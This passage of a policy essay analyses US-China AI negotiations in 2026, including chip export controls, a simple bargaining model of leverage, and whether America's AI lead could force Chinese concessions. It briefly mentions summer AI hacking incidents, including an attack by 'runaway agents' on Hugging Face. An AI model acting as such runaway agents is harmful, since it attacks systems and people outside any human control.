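The rule on rented computing and smuggling came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting and took effect on the day of the meeting. The Institute for Progress forecast that renting and smuggling would together supply almost 40 per cent of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, so Washington was threatening a supply more than large enough to matter in a negotiation.

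No report describes the United States offering to soften the rule in exchange for anything. Bloomberg attributed the new curbs to divisions within the administration, and tied their timing to the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections and the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped to draft the rule, sat beside Trump while he told Xi that they would "never have a problem". It looks as if the rule was meant to deny China chips and came before a summit by coincidence. Chips appear in neither of China's official accounts of the talks, the list of September outcomes and the readout from Shenzhen.

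A small model shows why denial is hard to use as leverage. China has a reason to accept a limit on its AI if

B + (r − a) × H > K

Here B is the value of what the United States offers, H is the harm that an American measure would do, r is the chance that Washington imposes the measure if China refuses the limit, and a is the chance that it does so even if China accepts. K is what China loses by accepting.

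As an invented example, suppose that H is 100 and Washington intends to keep its chip controls almost whatever China does, so that r is 0.95 and a is 0.9. The threat then adds only 5 to China's reasons for accepting, even though the controls do great harm. If the United States would lift them in return for a limit, a might fall to 0.2 and the threat would add 75. Proponents of strict controls want a to be close to 1 because they don't think any Chinese promise would make it safe to sell the best chips. That may be good policy, but it leaves the United States with little to offer China in a negotiation over the controls.

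Supporters of the strategy can answer that Aschenbrenner meant the offer to come only once an American victory was clear. In the model's terms, he expected B to become very large later, when superintelligence had produced medicines and other benefits. Those benefits did not yet exist in 2026, so an American negotiator could not offer them.

China, by contrast, suspended its minerals ban only until a set date, so Beijing could extend the suspension or let it lapse depending on what Washington did. The Commerce Ministry extended the suspension on 24 November, eight days after the chip rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that China was keeping the dispute over AI separate from the truce, and that it "retains a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further". In the model's terms, China kept its threat useful by keeping r high and a low.

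China did not retaliate after a serious blow, but its restraint did not amount to a concession on AI. The restraint could be a sign of American strength, though the timing allows other explanations. Bloomberg noted that Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that both the foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule.

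### Why the two governments agreed on anything

Of the explanations for why the United States and China agreed to talk about AI, American strength is the closest to the 2024 theory. Mythos Preview showed in April 2026 that an American company was well ahead in hacking, and Trump and Xi agreed to the talks within weeks. Trump saw himself as negotiating from strength. He said in August that the United States was "way ahead of number two", according to The Morung Express's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026).

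Xi's repeated requests for safeguards could also fit this explanation, because a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader. But Xi had agreed to human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, when the gap was smaller, so he didn't need Mythos Preview to make him cautious. In the bargain imagined in 2024, the leader would ask for limits and the follower would give way, but in 2026 it was China that asked for safeguards and the United States that refused most of them. Washington could have tested whether its lead had created an opening by asking Xi which limits he would accept on Chinese developers, but neither government has reported such a question.

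Shared alarm over the summer's AI hacking incidents explains part of the outcome. Stan reported that by September the United States was proposing an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The incidents can't explain why the dialogue began, because the plan for talks dates from May, before the attack on Hugging Face, but they better explain the alert channel. A government that detects an attack by runaway agents needs a quick way to tell its rival that it did not order the attack, and this helps both sides regardless of who has the better models.

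The trade truce best explains the setting and timing of the AI talks. Treasury Secretary Bessent pushed for the channel, the first session was part of the trade consultations, and the results appeared alongside tariff cuts and drug enforcement. Both presidents wanted the truce to last and needed something to announce at each meeting. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in September but valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. AI talks suited that purpose because they required little of either side.

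The truce doesn't explain why AI was on the agenda. Alarm about AI and the rapid progress of American models probably both contributed. The evidence can't fully separate them, since Mythos Preview both showed American strength and gave everyone a reason to worry. But the agreements required China to give up almost nothing. Even slight pressure or a mild shared interest is enough to produce a deal like that, so the dialogue and the channel are weak evidence of how much China would concede under real pressure. The second test can't be applied because it requires a major concession, and China hasn't made one.

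### Whether the lead was ever large enough

Supporters of the strategy have a good argument that the failure of the 2025 and 2026 talks to produce the bargain does not refute it, because the conditions for the bargain did not yet exist. Aschenbrenner's offer required it to be clear that America would win, and in 2026 it was not clear. The best Chinese models were only months behind, far short of the two-year lead in his example.

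The Chinese reaction supports the defence to some extent. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators in China said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Officials in Beijing may have thought otherwise in private, but the public comments were far from the recognition of defeat that Aschenbrenner considered necessary.

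The same defence works for a lead of any length. The theory can be tested only if someone says in advance how large a "clear" lead must be and how long China has to respond. Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028 at least provides a number. If American models led by that much, Washington made a specific offer, and China still accepted no limit that required a real sacrifice within a year or so, it would be hard to keep arguing that the lead was too small.

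Supporters could instead claim that leverage grows gradually with the lead. This claim is easier to check now, and the record doesn't favour it. The lead was about three months when China accepted human control of nuclear weapons in writing, and about five to seven months in the first half of 2026. With the larger lead, the United States got a promise to talk and a channel for emergencies. Two or three cases can't settle the question, especially since different presidents were negotiating over different things.

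The theory also assumes that the leading side wants limits. Trump opposed international rules on AI at every stage, so the third test failed because of a US decision, regardless of what China might have accepted. A different administration with the same lead could have learned more about China's intentions by offering it chips or mutual limits on the most dangerous training.

As of early December, Trump and Xi were due to meet again later that month at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. A written Chinese commitment to stop distillation, or a military rule with agreed definitions, would be the first concession to go clearly beyond the 2024 statement. It would count in favour of the strategy only if it came in return for something other than tariff relief or a further extension of the truce.
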